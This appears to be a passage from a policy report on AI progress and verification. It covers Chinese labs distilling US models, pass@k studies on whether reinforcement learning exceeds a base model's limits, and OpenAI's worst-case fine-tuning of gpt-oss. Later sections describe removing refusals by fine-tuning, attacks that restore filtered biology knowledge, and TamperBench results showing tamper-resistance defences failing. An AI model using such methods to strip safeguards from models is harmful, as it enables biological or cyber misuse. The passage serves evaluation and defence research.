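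Collecting the text is also only part of the work. Lambert notes that a new teacher's outputs often make a student unexpectedly worse, and that how to add them to an existing training recipe is a research problem. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert reports that developers of openly documented reasoning models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller teacher often works better.

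Training on the text, however, takes very little compute. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2, even 400 billion tokens would take

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP

which is under 3% of what Moonshot spent on Kimi K2's pretraining. A regulator who watched only the student's training compute would hardly notice the addition.

### Whether distillation is the main reason for China's progress

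A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave figures.

The size of the gap between Chinese and US models depends on how it is measured. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI guessed in its April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* that the gap had not changed much. A day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the model had come third on Artificial Analysis's index in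 July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a constant gap needs explaining, because the Chinese companies have much less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The Epoch AI essay estimates how much of such a difference distillation could make up:

- To match the GPQA science scores of R1's Qwen students without distillation, a developer would need several times more pretraining compute. Matching their maths scores would take orders of magnitude more.
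- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so this is an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The essay concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation could cut the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. If the gap is measured on a multiplicative scale, a saving by a factor of s covers log s / log 10 of a tenfold gap, so a factor of 2 covers 30% and a factor of 5 covers 70%. Distillation would make up most of the gap only if the factor were above √10, or about 3.2. "Several" could mean more or less than that, so even the best independent estimate leaves the official's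 claim open. The estimate is also only of potential savings, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute distillation actually saved.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the effect is large. Capable companies in a fiercely competitive market have put great effort into these campaigns, so they probably gained something. China's industry for expert-written training data is less developed than America's, so its developers may depend on US models for such data. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". But the effort shows only that distillation was worth what it cost. Lambert points out that developers pay for model access as they use it, which makes it one of the few ways to get more computing power without buying chips. A company would do this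 even for a modest improvement.

The main argument on the other side is that a model in RL has to learn from its own attempts, which a competitor's model can't write. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model its first successes on hard problems, after which RL produces the larger gains. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. Beren thinks Chinese companies that lost access could hire experts to write the examples or have a model train on the best of its own answers. The main evidence is R1-Zero, which became good at competition maths without any fine-tuning on example answers, although its base model had seen some OpenAI answers in pretraining. Maths is also a favourable case, and a few thousand good demonstrations could matter much more on long coding tasks, where a weak model may never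 succeed.

CNAS replies that a strong model can also help with RL by writing tasks or grading the student's attempts, and Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a grader. This was unlikely to have been decisive for DeepSeek. R1-Zero's main run produced about 5.3 million answers that each needed a score, and DeepSeek's 150,000 reported exchanges would have covered less than 3% of them even if all were used for grading. DeepSeek could have trained its own grader on Claude's grades, which would have required far fewer exchanges than scoring every answer with Claude. Lambert thinks DeepSeek probably did something like this or ran a small experiment.

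Lambert also expects the effect of distillation to shrink as developers spend more on RL. Distillation probably helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where US models are far ahead. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3's training. That argument doesn't apply to the older Claude and GPT models that the agencies list.

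Estimates for a single model could still be too low, because improvements accumulate. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford argues that distillation also gives a company's later models a better starting point. At DeepSeek, for example, R1 helped train V3, and V3's answers helped train R1. A skill that came from Claude in 2025 could reach a 2027 model through several generations of a company's own training data, and by then nobody would count it as distillation.

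The published evidence fits the developers' account better than the official's. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies considerable time and compute, especially in coding and tool use. But they also do large-scale RL and publish original methods that US researchers use and respect, as Chan told the House committee in April. Nobody has shown that distillation contributed more than everything else combined.

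### Evidence that could separate the causes

The ideal experiment, according to CNAS, would train a Chinese company's base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the company's training data nor the exchanges used for distillation, which are scattered among several US providers, and full-scale runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments on open models are affordable and could at least provide reference points, but they should continue through RL rather than stop after fine-tuning. If the model trained without distilled data caught up during RL, distillation would have saved time and compute. If it stayed behind, distillation would have given the other model something that RL could not.

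Test scores are much weaker evidence. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software problems than on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI test. Distilling coding skills could explain this difference, but so could developers putting their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

A loss of access would be more informative, and one may have started. Anthropic introduced new protections against distillation in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards at US companies. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter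 model.

This is the most direct evidence so far that distillation matters to a leading Chinese developer, but it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model. On 19 November a US rule began restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and the same source expects this to delay GLM-5.5 further. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of losing access to US models. The effect of losing the models would be much clearer at a company that kept its chips.

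The companies could settle most of the question. They know which answers they trained on and at what stage, and they can compare checkpoints from before and after. An inspector would need their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints to do the same. The finished model's style might give some hint of the teacher's identity, but the finished weights don't show how the model scored before it was trained on the teacher's answers.

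## Experiments on whether a base model limits its successors

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning (RL) only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. If so, a base model limits what any successor trained from it with RL can do, and an inspector could find that limit by asking a copy of the base the same questions many times. Others think RL can teach a model to solve problems that its base would practically never solve. In that case, even very thorough tests of the base would be a poor guide to what the owner's next model can do.

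### Pass@k

Most experiments on this question use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt appears unable to solve it in an ordinary test. Over 256 attempts, however, it has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of at least one correct answer. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, this falls to 23%.

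A test score is an average over many problems, so training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is 99.7%. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

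No model has an absolute ceiling in this sense, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*. Enough attempts would eventually produce a correct answer to any question, so the useful test is whether one appears within a practical number of attempts.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, provides the best-known evidence for a ceiling. It compared published RL-trained models with the models they started from. In maths, the starting models were mainly Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the six tests ranged from school problems to AIME. The RL-trained models did better when given a single attempt at each problem, but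 the base models overtook them on every test as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on maths problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 kept falling. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

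A model's correct answers on AIME may be lucky guesses, since there are only 1,000 possible answers and random guessing has a pass@256 of 23%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of six hard AIME problems that the base model had solved, five had at least one answer with correct reasoning. Six problems is a very small sample, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

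The ceiling applied to RL but not to distillation. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers stayed well above its own base at every k, so distillation had added something the base lacked. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL, or RL on tasks with many steps, would give a different result.

### Longer training and longer tasks

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) started from the 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 and continued RL for an unusually long time, periodically resetting the reference copy, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. ProRL reported that the model learned to solve problems its base could not, especially logic puzzles of kinds rare in pretraining.

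Wu and colleagues, a team that includes NVIDIA researchers, retested ProRL with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version solved 48 problems that the base never solved, so longer training did add some abilities, but it also failed on 175 that the base solved. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL scored 96% on one attempt and the base only 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the base 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%.

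The results for agents look different. Cursor concluded in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* that RL was increasing the range of problems the model could solve, because its average and best scores both rose during training. A rise in the best score at one number of attempts, k, doesn't show whether the base model would overtake the trained one at a larger k. Still, the finding fits two studies that varied k. In one, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026), RL on tool use gave an agent an advantage over its base model that grew with more attempts, while fine-tuning on the same training data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve.

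*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lasting advantage on four kinds of interactive task, including programming and database queries. But when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and its RL-trained version faced the same situation in a programming task, the RL version chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, that figure rose to 67.3%. RL had mainly taught the model to recover from errors and keep going. The RL version's advantage shrank when it had few turns, and disappeared on some tasks.

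### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks, because small improvements at each step multiply over a long task. If a base model gets each step of a 30-step task right 80% of the time, it finishes the task in 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.12% of attempts, which gives a pass@256 of 27%. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model finishes in 21% of attempts and almost always succeeds within 256 attempts. By the usual measure, RL has added a new ability, although the base model could already do every step. The same thing happens if the model gets no better at ordinary steps but learns to repair its mistakes. The distinction between a new ability and better reliability matters little to an inspector, because either way the owner has an agent that can do the task.

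The length of training also matters, but results don't improve steadily with it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles on which ordinary GRPO taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model nothing, because every attempt failed. Giving partial credit for each test a program passed helped the model start learning. The share of fully correct programs then stayed under 1% for about 450 steps before jumping to nearly 100%. Anyone who stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that the base model could not learn the task.

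More often, longer training raises accuracy without showing that the base model lacked the ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In the same paper, a small Qwen model learned through RL to solve 29 school maths problems that it had got wrong on its first try, but its base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

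A third cause is the limit on answer length. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models with their bases on physics and maths. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the bases often ran out of tokens before answering, and 82% of the change in score came from how often the models finished. With 64,000 tokens, the bases closed most of that gap. For ProRL's second version, finishing in time accounted for the whole gain in physics at the 8,000-token limit used in its training. Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the base had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the problems that only the base solved, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Eight attempts are too few to find rare successes, so the true gain is probably smaller. All 20 models started from bases that already reasoned at length,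 which may have left them less to learn.

The evidence is fairly strong that a base model sets a practical ceiling for its successors on maths and similar questions with one final answer. The evidence on agents suggests the opposite, but so far it comes from fewer models, most of them small.

### Models trained from scratch

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, so they can't easily tell whether later training added an ability or the base model already had it. Four studies avoid this problem by training their own models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) uses artificial arithmetic problems, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applies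 RL to checkpoints from early in pretraining. *EvoLM* (Qi and colleagues) varies each stage of training in turn.

| Study | Parameters | Pretraining | RL tasks | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | 10 billion tokens of arithmetic problems | Longer problems of the same kind | 128 |
| Shen and colleagues | 5 million to 1 billion | Up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games | Chess puzzles | 16 |
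| Bansal and colleagues | 1 and 4 billion | 50 billion tokens of text, a fifth of it maths | School and competition maths | 32 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1 and 4 billion | Up to 320 billion tokens of web text, then up to 50 billion of maths | School and competition maths | 16 |

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest explanation of when RL adds ability. Their problems are short stories, for example about animals in a zoo, that require a chosen number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it could raise both. The best training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally. RL on these raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and it helped even with problems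 of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. When the team trained only on the hardest problems, the gains largely disappeared.

This would explain many of the earlier results. Maths tests resemble the Qwen models' pretraining data, and ProRL's lasting gains came on unfamiliar puzzles. But the models in this study are tiny and were trained only on arithmetic stories. In a real model, it is much harder to tell where pretraining coverage ends.

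Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that RL narrows a model's range only when it follows fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions. When they applied RL directly to a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, its pass@1 on school maths problems rose from about 2% to 18%, and its pass@32 rose as well. In checkpoints fine-tuned on example solutions before RL, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and RL then slightly lowered it.

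That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in maths and still found narrowing. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining already included many worked solutions, so its base models behave more like the fine-tuned ones here. Another is that 32 attempts are too few to show the base model catching up. Some RL runs from early checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, also failed to improve at all, and the reported scores leave those runs out.

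In EvoLM, RL first raised the one-billion-parameter model's pass@16 on maths from 34.5 to 45.1. With more than four passes over the same problems, pass@16 fell again, even though a growing share of the answers was correct. EvoLM used only one RL algorithm, PPO, and its largest model had 4 billion parameters.

Shen and colleagues used chess to study the individual changes behind such averages, because a model's probability for every legal move is easy to calculate. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles with one correct line of play. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@16 hardly changed except in the smallest models. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move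 from below 5% probability into the model's top three and sometimes strengthened a wrong move it already preferred, and these two effects partly cancelled out.

Repeated sampling could have found some of those "discovered" moves. A move with a probability just under 5% would appear at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. The chess results therefore fit either view, depending on how rare a success must be to count as absent.

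### What predicts the gain from RL

Shen and colleagues also tried to predict a model's score after RL from its pretraining. Let L be the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on RL. Their formula for pass@1 is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score a model should reach with that much RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adds a constant g points for every tenfold increase in RL compute. If f(L) were 40% and g were 5 points (invented values), the model would score 40% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and 45% after 10²¹.

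The loss ranked models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation with the score of −0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and −0.99 at the largest. It predicted results after a lot of RL better than results before any RL. The gain per tenfold increase in compute depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens and less on model size. The same pattern held in 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on maths text. In Cursor's small experiment on Qwen, checkpoints with lower loss on code also did better after RL.

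The formula works only while scores are still rising. It includes no ceiling, and there was enough data to fit one only for the 20-million-parameter model. An inspector therefore can't use the formula to predict where a large model would stop improving.

Pass@k is easier to interpret. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both school and competition maths. This is expected, because GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves.

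The contents of the pretraining data matter too, sometimes more than the size of the model. Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning to the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model. On competition maths, this increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did. Zhang and colleagues found that a small amount of relevant text can be enough. They pretrained models on problems in one setting, plus a few of the simplest problems in a second setting, and then used RL on both. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model's skills did not carry over to it after RL. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations.

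### What an inspector could forecast

The loss is most useful for comparing two checkpoints from the same lineage. A single loss value is much less informative, because Shen and colleagues had to fit f(L) to many models trained in the same way, and an inspector would rarely have such a collection.

A high pass@k on a dangerous task is a clear warning, but a score of zero is only weak evidence that the model can't do it. If all n attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 1.2% for 256 attempts. If the true rate on some type of problem were 0.1%, the inspector's 256 attempts at one such problem would all fail 77% of the time. But an RL run with as many answers as R1-Zero's, about 5.3 million, would produce about 5,300 correct ones if all its problems were of this type.

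An inspector should also test easier versions of the task, because practice on those can enable a model to solve problems where its pass@128 was close to zero. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests measuring separately whether the model ever completes the whole task and whether it can do each step when someone sets it up. If it can do both, RL should make it reliable, but the outcome is less certain if it can do only the steps. In Qu's experiments on three small models, checkpoints that had mastered every step still failed to improve under RL when they never produced a complete solution. RL worked after a modest amount of fine-tuning on complete solutions. If the model lacks some of the steps, the owner will probably have to teach them in another way before using RL.

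Knowing the pretraining data would help with this last case, but the developer would have to disclose it, because the weights contain no list of texts and the difference between 0.1% and 1% is too small to guess from the outside. The inspector would also need to know when during training the copy was made. Qi and colleagues compared a model whose training was planned to end at 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at the same point in a run of 160 billion. After identical fine-tuning, the first model had a pass@16 score of 18.0 on the easiest competition problems, and the checkpoint had 9.4. Training programs usually make progressively smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, and the checkpoint had missed that stage. A copy taken in the middle of a run can therefore make the lineage look weaker than it is.

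All of these forecasts assume that the owner will use only RL, but continued pretraining changes the model that RL starts from. In EvoLM, RL without any additional maths text sometimes left a model worse than fine-tuning alone, and the benefit of RL grew as the amount of added maths text rose from 2 billion tokens to about 32 billion. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same total compute, splitting it between RL and further pretraining on problems with 11 to 14 operations gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for RL.

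Even a well-measured ceiling for RL applies to only one checkpoint, and the owner can replace that checkpoint through continued pretraining, as DeepSeek and Cursor did. Distillation from a stronger model can also raise the ceiling. After either step, the inspector would need to get a new copy and measure its pass@k again.

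## OpenAI's worst-case training test of gpt-oss

One way to find out what a checkpoint could become is to train it further and test the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. On 5 August 2025, the company released that model and the smaller gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download and modify. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team tried to turn it into the most dangerous model they could.

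### The logic of the test

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are of little use once someone trains the model to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues instead trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good RL software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

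Computing costs alone would do little to stop such an attacker from training a model from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours. At the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, this would cost $4.2 million, about as much as the attacker's assumed budget. The attacker mainly lacks expertise, data and experience from many trial runs.

The team measured danger against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The test covered biology and cybersecurity but left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the threshold and the team doubted that a little more training would change this.

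OpenAI wanted to know whether the trained model would reach High, and whether it would be more dangerous than open models already available. To answer the first question, OpenAI compared it mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. To answer the second, it compared the trained model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

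### Results in biology and cybersecurity

The team first used RL to cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, without reducing its general ability. For biology, the team also trained the model to research questions with a web browser and work with specialist material.

| Biology test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | 20% | Better | Worse |
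| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | Worse | One point better |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse |

Most of the improvement came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing. On the long written questions, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, were less reassuring than the table. On average, the trained model did about as well on them as o3, which was close to the High threshold.

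Training helped less in cybersecurity. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges, the trained model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3. Every model scored zero without hints on five simulated networks that required a complete attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

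### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the trained model did not reach High in either field. The comparison with other open models also favoured release, partly because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests and matched the trained gpt-oss on much of the biology. OpenAI had not maliciously fine-tuned those two models, so their worst-case scores would probably have been higher than the ones it used.

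Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this kind of comparison. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, risk can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking important. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well.

Outside reviewers improved the test but could not check the final judgement. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The company told METR that it had set thresholds for High in biology in advance, but did not share them. METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The start-up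 would need a large budget but might intend no harm, and someone could later misuse its model with much less money.

### A lower bound with a date

The test by Wallace and colleagues gives a lower bound on misuse, although they set out to find an upper bound. The worst case is the model's highest possible score on a dangerous task after training by any method an attacker has the resources to use. OpenAI measured the score for a few methods, and a method it didn't test could produce a higher one.

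Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a different view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release and say the tests give "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary ones. The result is an upper bound only if no attacker will do better than the tester. That was a fair assumption in August 2025, because OpenAI used its own RL software and few outsiders had anything as good, but it gets weaker every month.

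Someone with better data could get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI's test did. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, for instance. They also did no continued pretraining, unlike DeepSeek and Cursor. They had some evidence that more biology text would not bring quick gains. OpenAI's o4-mini was pretrained on about twice as much biology as gpt-oss, yet it did no better on the biology tests after the same removal of refusals. But o4-mini is a different model, and nobody tried adding the text to gpt-oss itself.

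A stronger teacher model could also raise the score. The team trained gpt-oss to imitate successful cybersecurity solutions from a forerunner of o3 and saw no improvement, but far better teachers exist now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates the company's Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It is uncertain whether gpt-oss could learn much from such a model, because student models often fail to benefit from teachers far more capable than they are.

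*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which appeared five months after the release, provides the clearest sign that further training could make the weights more capable. It applies RL to gpt-oss-120b while the model works on a single hard problem. The trained versions set records at the time on nearly all the problems tried, including a mathematics problem posed by Paul Erdős and a contest to write fast GPU code, where the best result ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars, and the previous records had needed closed frontier models. Each version specialized in one problem whose answers a program could score. That setup is a poor match for biology, where checking an answer may take a laboratory, but a closer match for hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked.

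### Newer open models

The comparison models have become outdated as quickly as the methods. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes for AI testing, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, TechInformed reported. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for cyber tasks a month earlier, had reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a target and initial access.

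This network was not one of the five OpenAI used, so the step counts can't be compared with gpt-oss's scores of zero. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the scores are presumably for the model as the company built it. If so, they are a baseline for a worst-case test rather than results from one. Even so, they make the question about gpt-oss less pressing, because an attacker who can download Kimi K3 has little reason to spend millions of dollars improving a weaker model.

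Z.AI was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also try to limit what derivative models can do by changing the weights they publish. The most successful attempt so far, described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), removed text on dangerous biology from the pretraining data so that later training would have no hidden knowledge to restore.

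They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspect terms, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A gentler version used in the last stage of training sent such documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

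The researchers measured the effect with public exam questions on topics close to biological weapons. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, versus 25% for random choice. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version that never shows the model the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on other subjects did not fall.

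The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the best of these safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

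The attack was small, however. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used 305 million tokens, 0.06% of the models' earlier training data. DeepSeek's additional pretraining between V3-Base and V3.2 used nearly 6,000 times as many tokens, although of general text. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands, and that the real obstacle may be getting good data. The collection of biology papers and questions they used had cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

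Filtered models still answered questions about a paper well when they were also given its abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text helped, but no combination remained effective in an open-book test after further training. Filtering also seems to work only for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic.

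OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's data and had halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources, with no visible effect on the model's biology scores. Zhang and colleagues found that RL can build on a small amount of relevant pretraining text, so halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it.

### Weights that resist tampering

Other defences start from a finished model and try to make its refusals hard to remove. An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a defence can therefore succeed either by stopping the model from learning to comply or by making it useless once it does.

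*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of such defences. It applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and searched for the most effective settings of each attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. The harmfulness score ran from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. The most harmful attack on each model raised this score above 0.74.

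They also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 and still left the models easy to corrupt. The best result against strong attacks was a drop in average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79, on one of the three models. Against a deliberately weak attack, with few steps and little harmful data, one tuned defence lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence was nearly useless against strong attacks. This difference may explain why developers of new defences often report better results than independent testers find.

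Most of the models were small, but early trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, not missing knowledge, so their findings aren't evidence against data filtering.

Some newer work avoids the problem by assuming a more limited attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) protects a small part of the weights from change and assumes that nobody will bypass, replace or retrain that part, since doing so would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true of casual users, but it would not hold for a company with a large training cluster, let alone the model's own developer.

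### What a verifier could rely on

A worst-case test is useful evidence if the tester states the budget, methods, data and date, and commits to a threshold beforehand. An inspector could then say, for example, that $1 million of further training with the methods available in a given month did not bring a model to expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, methods, architecture or tools change materially. The inspector would also need the developer's help, because a weaker team's failure to reach the threshold would be weak evidence, as with V3-Base.

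Filtering gives similar evidence about one body of knowledge and one amount of retraining. It protects mainly against outsiders, because the developer still has the documents it removed and can train the next checkpoint on them. An agreement that relied on filtering would also need to cover the developer's later training runs.

Neither approach limits general ability. Reasoning and programming skills come from too much of the training data to be filtered out, and customers pay for them. General ability also affects the narrow skills. When the trained gpt-oss failed at hacking, Wallace and colleagues found that it had usually managed its time badly, misused a tool or given up too early on a good idea. A developer who fixed those faults to sell a better office assistant would probably also improve the model's hacking.

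## The Pangu dispute and the detection of shared ancestry

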